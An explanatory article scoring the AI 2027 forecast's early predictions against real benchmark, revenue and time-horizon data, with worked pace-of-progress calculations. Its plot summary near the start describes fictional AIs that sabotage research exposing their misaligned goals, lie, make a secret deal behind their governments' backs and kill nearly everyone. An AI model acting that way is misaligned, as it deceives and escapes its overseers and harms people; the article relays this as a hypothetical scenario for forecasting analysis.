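# Combining AI 2027's early hits and misses into one verdict

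## What AI 2027 predicted for 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* is a mostly month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might get from the chatbots of early 2025 to machines that outperform people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Five authors published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small AI forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Forecasts about AI are often too vague to check, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates, benchmark scores and dollar amounts, partly so that people can later work out who was right.

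AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until 2024. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he posted an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted sweeping US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander lists some of that scenario's misses, including a flood of AI propaganda that never came and chip controls that it predicted for mid-2024 but that arrived in late 2022. Alexander, a blogger, turned the team's material for AI 2027 into a readable story. Their coauthors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, who wrote the supplement on computing power.

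AI 2027 was written one period at a time, by asking at each point what would happen next. The first draft was scrapped and the story was written again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

### The story

AI 2027's two main companies are fictional. OpenBrain stands for whichever US company leads, and DeepCent for its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2025 the public gets its first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, but they are unreliable. Meanwhile, OpenBrain builds the world's largest datacentres and trains Agent-1, a model intended mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 Agent-1 starts to speed up that research. In mid-2026 China's leadership becomes alarmed and begins to centralise the country's AI research around DeepCent. At the end of 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, a much cheaper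 model, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house, but Chinese spies steal it in February. In March comes Agent-3, which codes better than the best human programmers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best coders working at 30 times human speed. This speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because coding is not the only bottleneck. By September, Agent-4 speeds it up about 50-fold. But Agent-4's goals differ from those OpenBrain tried to give it, and it sabotages research that might expose this. In October, a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

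The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the American and Chinese AIs later strike a sham peace deal without their governments' knowledge. In mid-2030, the AI they jointly built kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers catch copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, shut it down, and return to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. The President gives OpenBrain most of the trailing US companies' computing power, and the contest with China continues into 2028. The AI Futures Project does not endorse either ending as a plan.

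### Terms and units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's public model of 2025, Agent-0, takes 10^27 FLOP, about 50 times as much, and Agent-1 takes 4×10^27. AI 2027 counts chips in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024.

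Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above revenue for the calendar year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects $14 billion in revenue for the leading company for all of 2025, while the matching annualized figure in the scenario is $18 billion.

Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a kind of work. At 1.5x, people with AI do in one week what would take them a week and a half alone. Coding uplift covers only writing software, and it is larger than uplift for AI research as a whole because researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to run. AI 2027 uses a stricter measure, the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is the uplift to algorithmic progress inside the leading company, including the time spent waiting. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing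 power, so a multiplier of 1.5 would make overall progress only about 1.25x as fast.

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, popularized the measure. The story's first big milestone of 2027 is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

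### The claims that can now be checked

Five chapters cover 2025 and 2026. The authors put most of their numbers in footnotes and supplements, so a reader who follows only the main text meets few of them. Several are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks:

- OSWorld has basic tasks on a computer, where a typical person scores about 70%.
- SWE-bench Verified has real bugs and requests from open-source software.
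- Cybench has hacking challenges.
- RE-Bench has AI research engineering problems, and a score of 1.3 matches top experts given eight hours.

The US research institute RAND defines security levels (SL) from 1 to 5 by how capable an attacker a company can keep out.

The table draws on the text and footnotes of AI 2027, Dean's supplement, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which spells out some further figures for revenue, valuation, uplift and time horizon.

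| Chapter | Capabilities | Investment | Adoption | Politics and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid 2025 | Agents score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but are unreliable in practice | Agent-0 finishes training at 10^27 FLOP; OpenBrain is worth $500 billion in June | Assistants struggle to find users; the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month; coding agents sometimes save hours or days | Nothing specific |
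| Late 2025 | Agent-1 is "great at helping with AI research", good at hacking, and could help bioweapon designers; rivals are 3–9 months behind | OpenBrain's datacentres hold 2.5 million H100-equivalents, with $100 billion spent and 2 GW online; new sites will allow a run of 10^28 FLOP | Leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenBrain assures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests |
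| Early 2026 | 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench, 1.3 on RE-Bench; progress multiplier of 1.5 | Over 2025 OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion, world datacentre spending doubles to $400 billion, and the US adds over 5 GW of AI power | AI company revenues have tripled over 2025; savvy workers automate routine parts of their jobs | OpenBrain is at SL2 and working towards SL3 |
| Mid 2026 | DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models | China holds about 12% of the world's AI computing power; over 80% of its new chips go to one new zone | Nothing specific | China starts to nationalize AI research and plans to steal OpenBrain's model; OpenBrain reaches SL3 |
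| Late 2026 | Agent-1-mini costs a tenth as much as Agent-1; multiplier of 1.9; 80% time horizon of about three working weeks | $600 billion of datacentre spending in the year; OpenBrain is worth $2.5 trillion | Annualized revenue of $55 billion; stock market up 30% in the year; turmoil for junior programmers | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington; the Defense Department contracts with OpenBrain directly |

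Some of these predictions differ between documents. Dean's supplement gives the leading company $45 billion of revenue over 2026 as a whole, but the summary box on the current website of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain $35 billion for the same year. A real company that took in $40 billion would be ahead of one forecast and behind the other. The two also disagree on the electricity that AI uses worldwide in 2026, with 29 GW in the supplement and 38 GW in the box. The story's wording has also changed a little. In the April 2025 text, the Defense Department "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain in late 2026, whereas on the website it now "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" that work. The April wording is the fair one to score because it is the prediction made in advance.

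### Two misreadings

*AI 2027* predicted that the AI agents of mid-2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but "in practice unreliable", and that people would share funny stories online about their mistakes. In its scenario, Agent-1 still fails in early 2026 at simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before. *AI 2027* compares it to a scatterbrained employee who needs careful managing. An agent botching a restaurant booking in 2025 is therefore a hit for the forecast, not evidence against it. There is a stronger case against the early chapters in the footnotes, which give these same agents very high benchmark scores.

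2027 was the authors' most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. The other misreading is to treat it as their median, the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. The median can be later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 18% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over the decades after. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is the median.

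At publication, team members' medians for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030. Alexander wrote in his launch post that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the stretch in which AI rapidly improves itself, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the website to prevent misunderstandings on this point.

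Readers had some excuse, since the website also calls the scenario the team's "best guess". The scenario uses the mode only for the start date. The pace after that, from AIs that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AIs that beat everyone at everything within about a year, was roughly the authors' median, though they allowed that it could be up to five times slower or faster. This matters for scoring because reality could run somewhat behind the story and still roughly match the authors' medians.

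### Numbers, events and moods

The table contains three kinds of claims, some easier to score than others. Some are numbers with a date, such as 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Readers can compare these with the real figures to see how far ahead or behind they are. Others describe events, such as China nationalizing its AI research. An event can happen fully, partly or not at all, and it is hard to say how fast it is going. The rest describe a general mood. By late 2026 in the story, people have stopped saying that the hype may blow over and now "guess this is the next big thing". Most readers could find evidence for that and for the opposite.

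Much of the text hardly counts as prediction. The late 2025 chapter describes at length how companies train a model to follow a written specification of its behaviour, which the AI Futures Project concedes in its own grading was already true when the scenario came out. Some of the most specific details are illustrative. The Defense Department deal has a particular legal form and priority rating, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that they were "not at all confident" in that form and picked one to be concrete. If the contract turned out to have a different form, that should count very little against them.

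The form of the predictions also varies by topic. The investment predictions are numerical, as are many of the capabilities predictions, but few of the political ones are. A purely numerical score will therefore barely reflect whether governments behaved as AI 2027 predicted.

The results for 2025 are mixed. By the AI Futures Project's count, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion against the scenario's $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% against a predicted 85%. The project averaged such results and arrived at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. But an average lets a strong revenue figure offset a weak coding score, and it isn't obvious that it should. The events in the 2027 chapters depend on AI that speeds up AI research and on the chips to run it. They could still happen if the stock market rose by 10% instead of 30%, or if the predicted protest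 in Washington never took place. A verdict therefore requires deciding how to combine the predictions that were too high with those that were too low, and which early claims matter most for whether 2027 goes as the scenario describes.

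## How one prediction is turned into a pace of progress

The AI Futures Project built its 65% figure from scores for single predictions. It calls each score a pace of progress, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario, 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast. It describes its method in four steps: write a detailed trajectory of the future, wait, estimate how fast reality is moving along that trajectory, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. The third step requires a starting value, a predicted value with a date, and the real value on that date.

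### The formula

Let S be the starting value, P the value the scenario predicted for some date, and A the actual value on that date. If the scenario's quantity grows in a straight line, by the same amount each month, the pace is the share of the predicted gain that really happened:

pace = (A − S) / (P − S)

Suppose a quantity starts at 40, and the scenario puts it at 60 a year later. If it reaches only 50 by then, the pace is 0.5, because the scenario put it at 50 after six months.

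Money tends to multiply instead. A company that doubles in value every year adds more dollars each year than the year before, so the formula needs logarithms:

pace = ln(A / S) / ln(P / S)

Suppose a scenario predicts that a company's value will grow from $100 billion to $400 billion in two years. At a steady growth rate, it would pass $200 billion after one year. A real company worth $200 billion at the end of the two years has therefore made one year of the predicted progress in two, so its pace is 0.5. The straight-line formula would give 0.33. The exponential formula also suits computing power and time horizons, which people usually describe by how long they take to double. Benchmark scores are percentages and can't keep doubling, so the straight line suits them better, at least away from the two ends of the scale.

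When reality reaches P late, a shortcut for finding the pace of progress is to divide the time the scenario allowed by the time reality took. This works for any shape of curve.

The fourth step recalculates the remaining dates at 65% of the predicted pace. AI 2027 places takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, between January and December 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21 divided by 0.65 is about 32 months, or December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after publication, which becomes about 51 months, or mid-2029. This matches the project's window for takeoff at 65% pace, late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

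### Two worked examples

In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes fixes for 500 software problems, and the software's own tests decide whether each fix passes. The AI Futures Project used a starting value of 72%, which is probably the score of OpenAI's o3 model. Epoch AI's analysis of a forecasting survey, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, gives that score as 71.7%. AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best score the project counted was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

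pace = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

The number of problems solved rose from 360 to about 373, while the scenario predicted 425. The exponential formula gives a pace of 0.21, so the choice of formula hardly matters here.

OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario had its leading company at $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that valuation by October. Counting in whole months, the rise took two months in the scenario and six in reality, so progress ran at one third of the predicted pace. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, Eli Lifland gave the project's own figure as 44%.

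Loose dates could explain the gap. From 3 April, it is 59 days to 1 June, 88 to 30 June and 181 to 1 October. The pace is therefore 0.33 if "June" means the start of the month and 0.49 if it means the end, and 44% lies between them. The project may instead have compared values at the end of 2025, its cutoff for grading. If the scenario's company was worth $1 trillion by then and OpenAI was still at $500 billion, the exponential formula gives 0.42. But Lifland dates the scenario's $1 trillion to April 2026, which would raise the result to about 0.55. None of these calculations gives exactly 44%, so the safest conclusion is that OpenAI's valuation grew at between a third and a little over half of the predicted pace in 2025.

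### Short intervals exaggerate delays

OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted. The pace this implies depends on how far ahead the prediction was made. A four-month delay gives a pace of 0.33 if the prediction was made two months ahead, and 0.83 if it was made 20 months ahead.

Valuations and benchmark records also move in jumps, when a company sells shares or releases a model, so the pace measured over a short interval may mostly reflect the timing of one release. A few months after the grading, Lifland judged that valuations were about on trend.

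The fourth step makes this worse. Using only the SWE-bench score of 0.19 would move the start of takeoff from January 2027 to mid-2034, and using only the valuation score of one third would move it to mid-2030. Nobody at the AI Futures Project draws either conclusion, and averaging many scores is partly a way to avoid such conclusions.

Measuring the same benchmark over a longer interval gives a less extreme pace. Respondents to the 2025 forecasting survey predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and Epoch AI put the outcome at 80.9%. The starting score was 71.7%, so it rose 9.2 of the predicted 16.3 points, a pace of 0.56. The respondents were also too optimistic, but the pace measured against their forecast is almost three times the 0.19 for AI 2027.

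### Wrong starting values

The formula treats S as known, but for some quantities it is only an estimate. Suppose forecasters believe that a quantity stands at 10 and predict 14 in a year's time. A year later it stands at 10.5, which gives a pace of 0.13. Then they learn that the true starting value was 7. The quantity grew by 3.5, against a predicted 4, so they were nearly right about the speed but badly wrong about the level.

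This happened with the project's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, which got a pace of only 17%, mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate for early 2025. Lifland commented on the Second Thoughts post that he wasn't sure how best to handle it. The low score reflects a real error, since lower uplift puts the scenario's milestones further away. But it shouldn't delay the scenario the way progress at 17% of the predicted pace would.

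A mistake in the predicted line has a similar effect. The AI Futures Project found that METR's 80% time horizon for coding was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from its April 2025 model. The figure was 0.66 times when compared with the trajectory on the graph it originally shared, which contained an error.

### Series that don't move, and claims without numbers

If A equals S, the pace is zero, so the fourth step divides by zero and postpones every later event forever. The AI Futures Project ran into a case like this with public salience, meaning how prominent AI is in people's minds. In its August 2026 regrade, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team calls this its biggest predictive error. The survey it had chosen showed no movement, although the team thought AI was plainly more salient than a year earlier, and it wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure. The formula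 gives the same zero whether nothing is happening or the survey question is a poor measure. If a series falls below its starting value, the pace is negative, which is even harder to turn into a date.

Some numerical predictions can't be turned into a pace of progress. AI 2027 predicted that OpenBrain's rivals would be 3–9 months behind it in late 2025, but the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead among top US companies at 0–2 months. The prediction missed, but a smaller lead than predicted doesn't mean progress was slow, and there is no sensible way to compute a pace from it.

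Other predictions have no number, and the AI Futures Project commented on these one by one. For example, AI 2027 predicted that real deployments in late 2025 would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in AI 2027 limits the prediction to incidents that users didn't prompt, and this one was only partly prompted, so the project left it unclear how much it should count. Vague wording also makes predictions hard to grade. One reader commenting on the project's grading gave the prediction of "frequently updated" models a B− to B, because he had taken "frequently" to mean every day or week. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the scenario places such frequent updates in early 2027, so their absence in 2025 wasn't a miss.

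### The autumn 2025 check

The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reached a much more favorable verdict than the AI Futures Project did. Written about six months after the scenario came out, it took "mid-2025" to mean August and judged that progress was "roughly one month behind". On SWE-bench Verified, it cited scores of 80% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for Anthropic's next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 29 September. The AI Futures Project put Opus 4.1's score at only 74.5% and called progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow".

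The scores differ mainly because of the number of attempts. The higher ones come from a setup in which the model tries each problem several times in parallel and a separate scoring model picks the answer to submit. The lower ones come from a plain run. Using a minimal agent, with very little software to help the model work, can also lower the score. According to a comment reproduced in *SE Gyges' response to AI-2027*, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reached only 67% that way. The table applies the straight-line formula to each score, with 72% as the start and 85% as the prediction.

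| Score | Model and conditions | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | Claude Opus 4, minimal agent | −0.38 |
| 74.5% | Claude Opus 4.1, AI Futures Project's figure | 0.19 |
| 80% | Claude Opus 4.1, forum post's figure | 0.62 |
| 82% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, parallel attempts, late September | 0.77 |

The last figure is too high because it ignores the extra month. If the target date was the end of August, five months after publication, and reaching 82% took six months, the pace falls to 0.64.

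A critic replying to *Checking in on AI-2027* doubted that parallel attempts should count. He argued that they might cost more than paying a person to do the work, and that the scoring model might not carry over to software outside the benchmark. The post's author answered that benchmarks measure capability, not cost, and that before 2025 no amount of money could have bought these results. Both arguments are reasonable, and AI 2027's footnote doesn't settle the question, since it states only that agents "will score 85%". For calculating a pace, it matters more that the starting and actual scores come from the same conditions. The critic also made that comparison, starting from the 70.3% that an earlier Claude model had scored with parallel attempts. From there, the prediction required a gain of about 3 points a month, and the actual gain was about 2, which is a pace of roughly 0.67.

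Even on the higher scores, "about a month behind" describes the delay but not the pace, because the prediction was only four or five months old. The post's author accepted this in the replies and calculated that the events AI 2027 places in January 2027 would arrive around June 2027 if progress were 25% slower, and around August if it were 33% slower. He didn't think a delay of five to seven months was drastic. The critic thought a slowdown of a third was enough to matter over two or three years, and noted that the best parallel score had risen by only 1.8 points in the previous four months. At that rate, 85% was nearly seven months away.

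That last estimate held up well. The record was 80.9% in late February 2026. In April, according to a commenter on the forum page for the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Scores therefore passed 85% about a year after AI 2027 came out. The shortcut gives a pace of 0.25 if the scenario meant the end of June 2025, or about 0.4 if it meant the end of August.

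The forum check made a similar comparison for OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, where AI 2027 predicted a rise from 38% to 65%. Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in late September, and on 3 October an agent built by the company Simular on OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 70%, taking the best of ten attempts. Both scores were on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark, and the critic estimated that the best score on the original was about 55.6%. That gives a pace of 0.65 before adjusting for the late date, compared with 0.89 using Sonnet 4.5's score. The author replied that the repairs had raised some models' scores and lowered others', with OpenAI's Operator dropping from 38% to 31%. That is a reasonable defence of using the new version, but the prediction started from Operator's old score, so a careful comparison would have to start from 31% instead.

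### A benchmark that people no longer trust

The pace is lopsided because a percentage score can't exceed 100%. Starting from 72%, a score of 100% would have given AI 2027's prediction a pace of only 2.15, while there was plenty of room for a pace of zero or less. Predictions closer to 100% leave less room to beat them.

A percentage point near the top of a benchmark can also represent more progress than one lower down. The commenter on the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* converted SWE-bench scores into time horizons, using estimates of how long each problem took people. By his method, the jump from 80.8% to 93.9% raised the 50% time horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. He had never published the method because he believed that scores level off well below 100%, and that if the ceiling is unknown, the time horizons "could really be anything".

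There is good evidence that many of the remaining problems were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was tests that reject correct fixes over an unstated detail. In one case the tests import a function by a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. Other tests check for features that aren't in the description.

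59.4% of 138 is 82 flawed problems. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, just below the 85% that AI 2027 predicted, so if the flawed problems were unsolvable, no model could have scored fully on pace. This ceiling is a rough estimate, since OpenAI describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model may sometimes guess the hidden requirement.

Models may also have seen the answers during training. The benchmark draws on public software that AI companies use as training data, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them showed that it knew the software's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, more than twice the 2.5-point gain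 behind AI 2027's score of 0.19. Because flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, it is hard to tell whether 0.19 is too high or too low.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-bench Pro in July, found about 30% of its tasks broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then the best score there had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra notes that AI companies still publish SWE-bench results, now with footnotes about memorization. He wants every leaderboard to come with a record of its audits, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems.

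This question now matters less for AI 2027. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project stopped grading its mid-2025 benchmark predictions because they were old, so the 0.19 no longer counts towards AI 2027's overall score.

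## Capabilities: mathematics, coding and reliable agents

SWE-bench Verified no longer counts towards the score, so judging AI 2027's capability forecasts requires other evidence. The early chapters deal mostly with coding, computer use, hacking and AI research engineering, the skills the plot depends on. They hardly mention mathematics, where the largest advance of 2026 came.

### Mathematics

In July 2025, AI models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, but none solved problem 6, which is usually the hardest. At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42. Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted in January that AI would probably solve the hardest problem that year. In August, on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she marked the prediction as decisively achieved.

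FrontierMath is a harder test. Epoch AI built it from research-level problems whose answers software can check. The best score was 2% until OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24% at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI puts it at 40.7% at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

Open problems are a different kind of test, because nobody knows the answers in advance. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen of them with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software confirmed. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. When Todd wrote about it in October, nobody had formally validated the solution, and he thought validation could take several years.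 By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

AI's ability to write up mathematical results seems to have lagged behind its ability to find them. In January, Cotra gave about a 20% chance that in 2026 AI would write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. By August she thought the mathematics was good enough, but several people told her that AI agents couldn't yet explain their research well enough to write the paper. She called the outcome of her prediction ambiguous, but said AI had beaten it in spirit.

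AI 2027's chapters for 2025 and 2026 contain no dated prediction about mathematics, and none of the four benchmarks in their footnotes tests it. The closest remark is that Agent-1 has "PhD-level knowledge of every field", but this comes in a passage about bioweapons and concerns knowledge, not the ability to prove anything new. Any amount of progress in mathematics, including none, would therefore be consistent with these chapters.

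The largest surprise of the period can't be scored as a hit or a miss, because the pace formula needs a predicted value and the scenario doesn't give one. The 2025 forecasting survey, which the AI Futures Project helped to analyse, could supply a substitute. Its median respondent expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Starting from o3's 24%, the actual 40.7% gives a pace of (40.7 − 24) / (40 − 24) ≈ 1.04. But this scores the survey's respondents rather than the scenario, and it stops before the big jump. Longer-range forecasts did much worse. In December 2024, the median respondent in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers didn't expect AI to solve something like a Millennium problem until around 2054.

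Leaving mathematics out still affects the verdict, because an average of predictions covers only what AI 2027 predicted. If AI 2027 had extrapolated FrontierMath scores to the end of 2026, as most people did at the time, its capabilities score would almost certainly be higher.

AI 2027 contains most of the reasoning needed to predict the gains in mathematics. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project lists three reasons why Agent-1 is so good at AI research, one of which is that coding is an easy domain for "procedural feedback". Software can run a program, check whether it works and reward the model, millions of times over. Mathematics shares this feature, and the same training method, reinforcement learning, has driven the gains in both, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains in its summary of an MIT Technology Review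 article. AI 2027 applies the idea to coding but doesn't extend it to mathematics.

The mathematics results have less clear implications for the 2027 chapters. They are good evidence that models can have new ideas, at least where a computer can check the answer. But in the scenario, AI research also requires "research taste", the ability to decide what to study next and which experiments to run. With a famous open problem, mathematicians have already done that part of the work by deciding that the problem matters.

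### Coding and the two trajectories

For coding, the main alternative to SWE-bench Verified is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models a set of software tasks that skilled people have also done. For each model, it fits a curve in which the chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · ln(t)

The numbers a and b differ from model to model. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is e^(a/b). At p = 0.8 the left side is ln(4), about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). If a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, b is small and the two horizons are far apart.

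GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, 5.5 times shorter. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes, about 14 times shorter. In six months the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold, while the 80% horizon, which AI 2027's trajectories use, grew about two and a half times.

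When the GPT-5 result came out, tdo (2025) posted the figures on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. One reader replied that they looked like strong evidence against AI 2027. The graph that the scenario's authors had shared had a line reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. The reader didn't see how any model could close that gap by December, and none did.

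That graph had the error, and the AI Futures Project's grading put progress at 0.66 times the pace of the graph's line. For the other comparison, which gave 1.04, the project took the runs of its April 2025 forecasting model that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does, and picked a central one. The 1.04 is the better test of what the model implied, while the 0.66 is the better test of what AI 2027 told its readers. Using only the 1.04 seems a little generous, since anyone who relied on the graph in 2025 would have expected much longer horizons than they got. The project thinks its newer model would have given a figure between the two.

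The trajectory behind the 1.04 also becomes very steep. It reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. Getting there from Opus 4.6's one hour in February would take almost seven doublings in about ten months, or one every month and a half.

Actual progress was fast, but slower than the trajectory. The 80% horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026, according to Todd, who in October thought his forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was still on track. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, and at that rate 3 hours in April would become 12 hours in December. A reasonable guess for the end of 2026 is therefore 6 to 12 hours, between a twentieth and a tenth of what the trajectory requires.

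The best 80% horizon in spring 2025 was o3's 20 minutes, so the exponential formula gives a pace of ln(18) / ln(360) ≈ 0.49 for 6 hours and 0.61 for 12 hours. But the formula assumes steady doubling, and this trajectory is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the curve stays low for most of the period and then rises steeply. If, for example, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the predicted line would pass 6 hours after 60% of the period and 12 hours after 71%, making the pace 0.60 to 0.71. Actual horizons matched the trajectory in February and will probably be well behind it in December, although AI progress didn't slow down in between.

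The revised model sets an even higher bar. The trajectory that the AI Futures Project hand-built in it to match AI 2027's speed needs a time horizon of about a year by the end of 2026. No estimate of current models on METR's tasks comes close to that. Yet *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true if long time horizons matter less for speeding up research than the model assumed.

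AI Futures Project had already begun to doubt time horizon as a measure. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still called time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. The update cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. By August, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team was unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and it now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

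### What the time horizon can't settle

METR's measurements became less reliable as the models improved, because the task set had too few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. A single measurement this imprecise can't show whether actual progress is ahead of or behind a predicted trajectory. Cotra also notes that the human times for many of the longest tasks are guesses, because nobody timed a person doing them.

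METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) changed the task set and the software that runs the tests. It gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 models that had old ones, and these generally fall within the old confidence intervals. The trend through the new estimates is faster, though, which was one reason for the AI Futures Project's April revision. The 1.04 figure already includes an adjustment for the new version.

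Errors in the human times affect the length of the time horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis in November, treating each human time as an uncertain estimate. The doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by about as much as individual people differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error of a factor of 2.3 could turn 12 hours into 28, still far short of the 120 needed to meet the prediction for the end of 2026.

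If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, which could also distort the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

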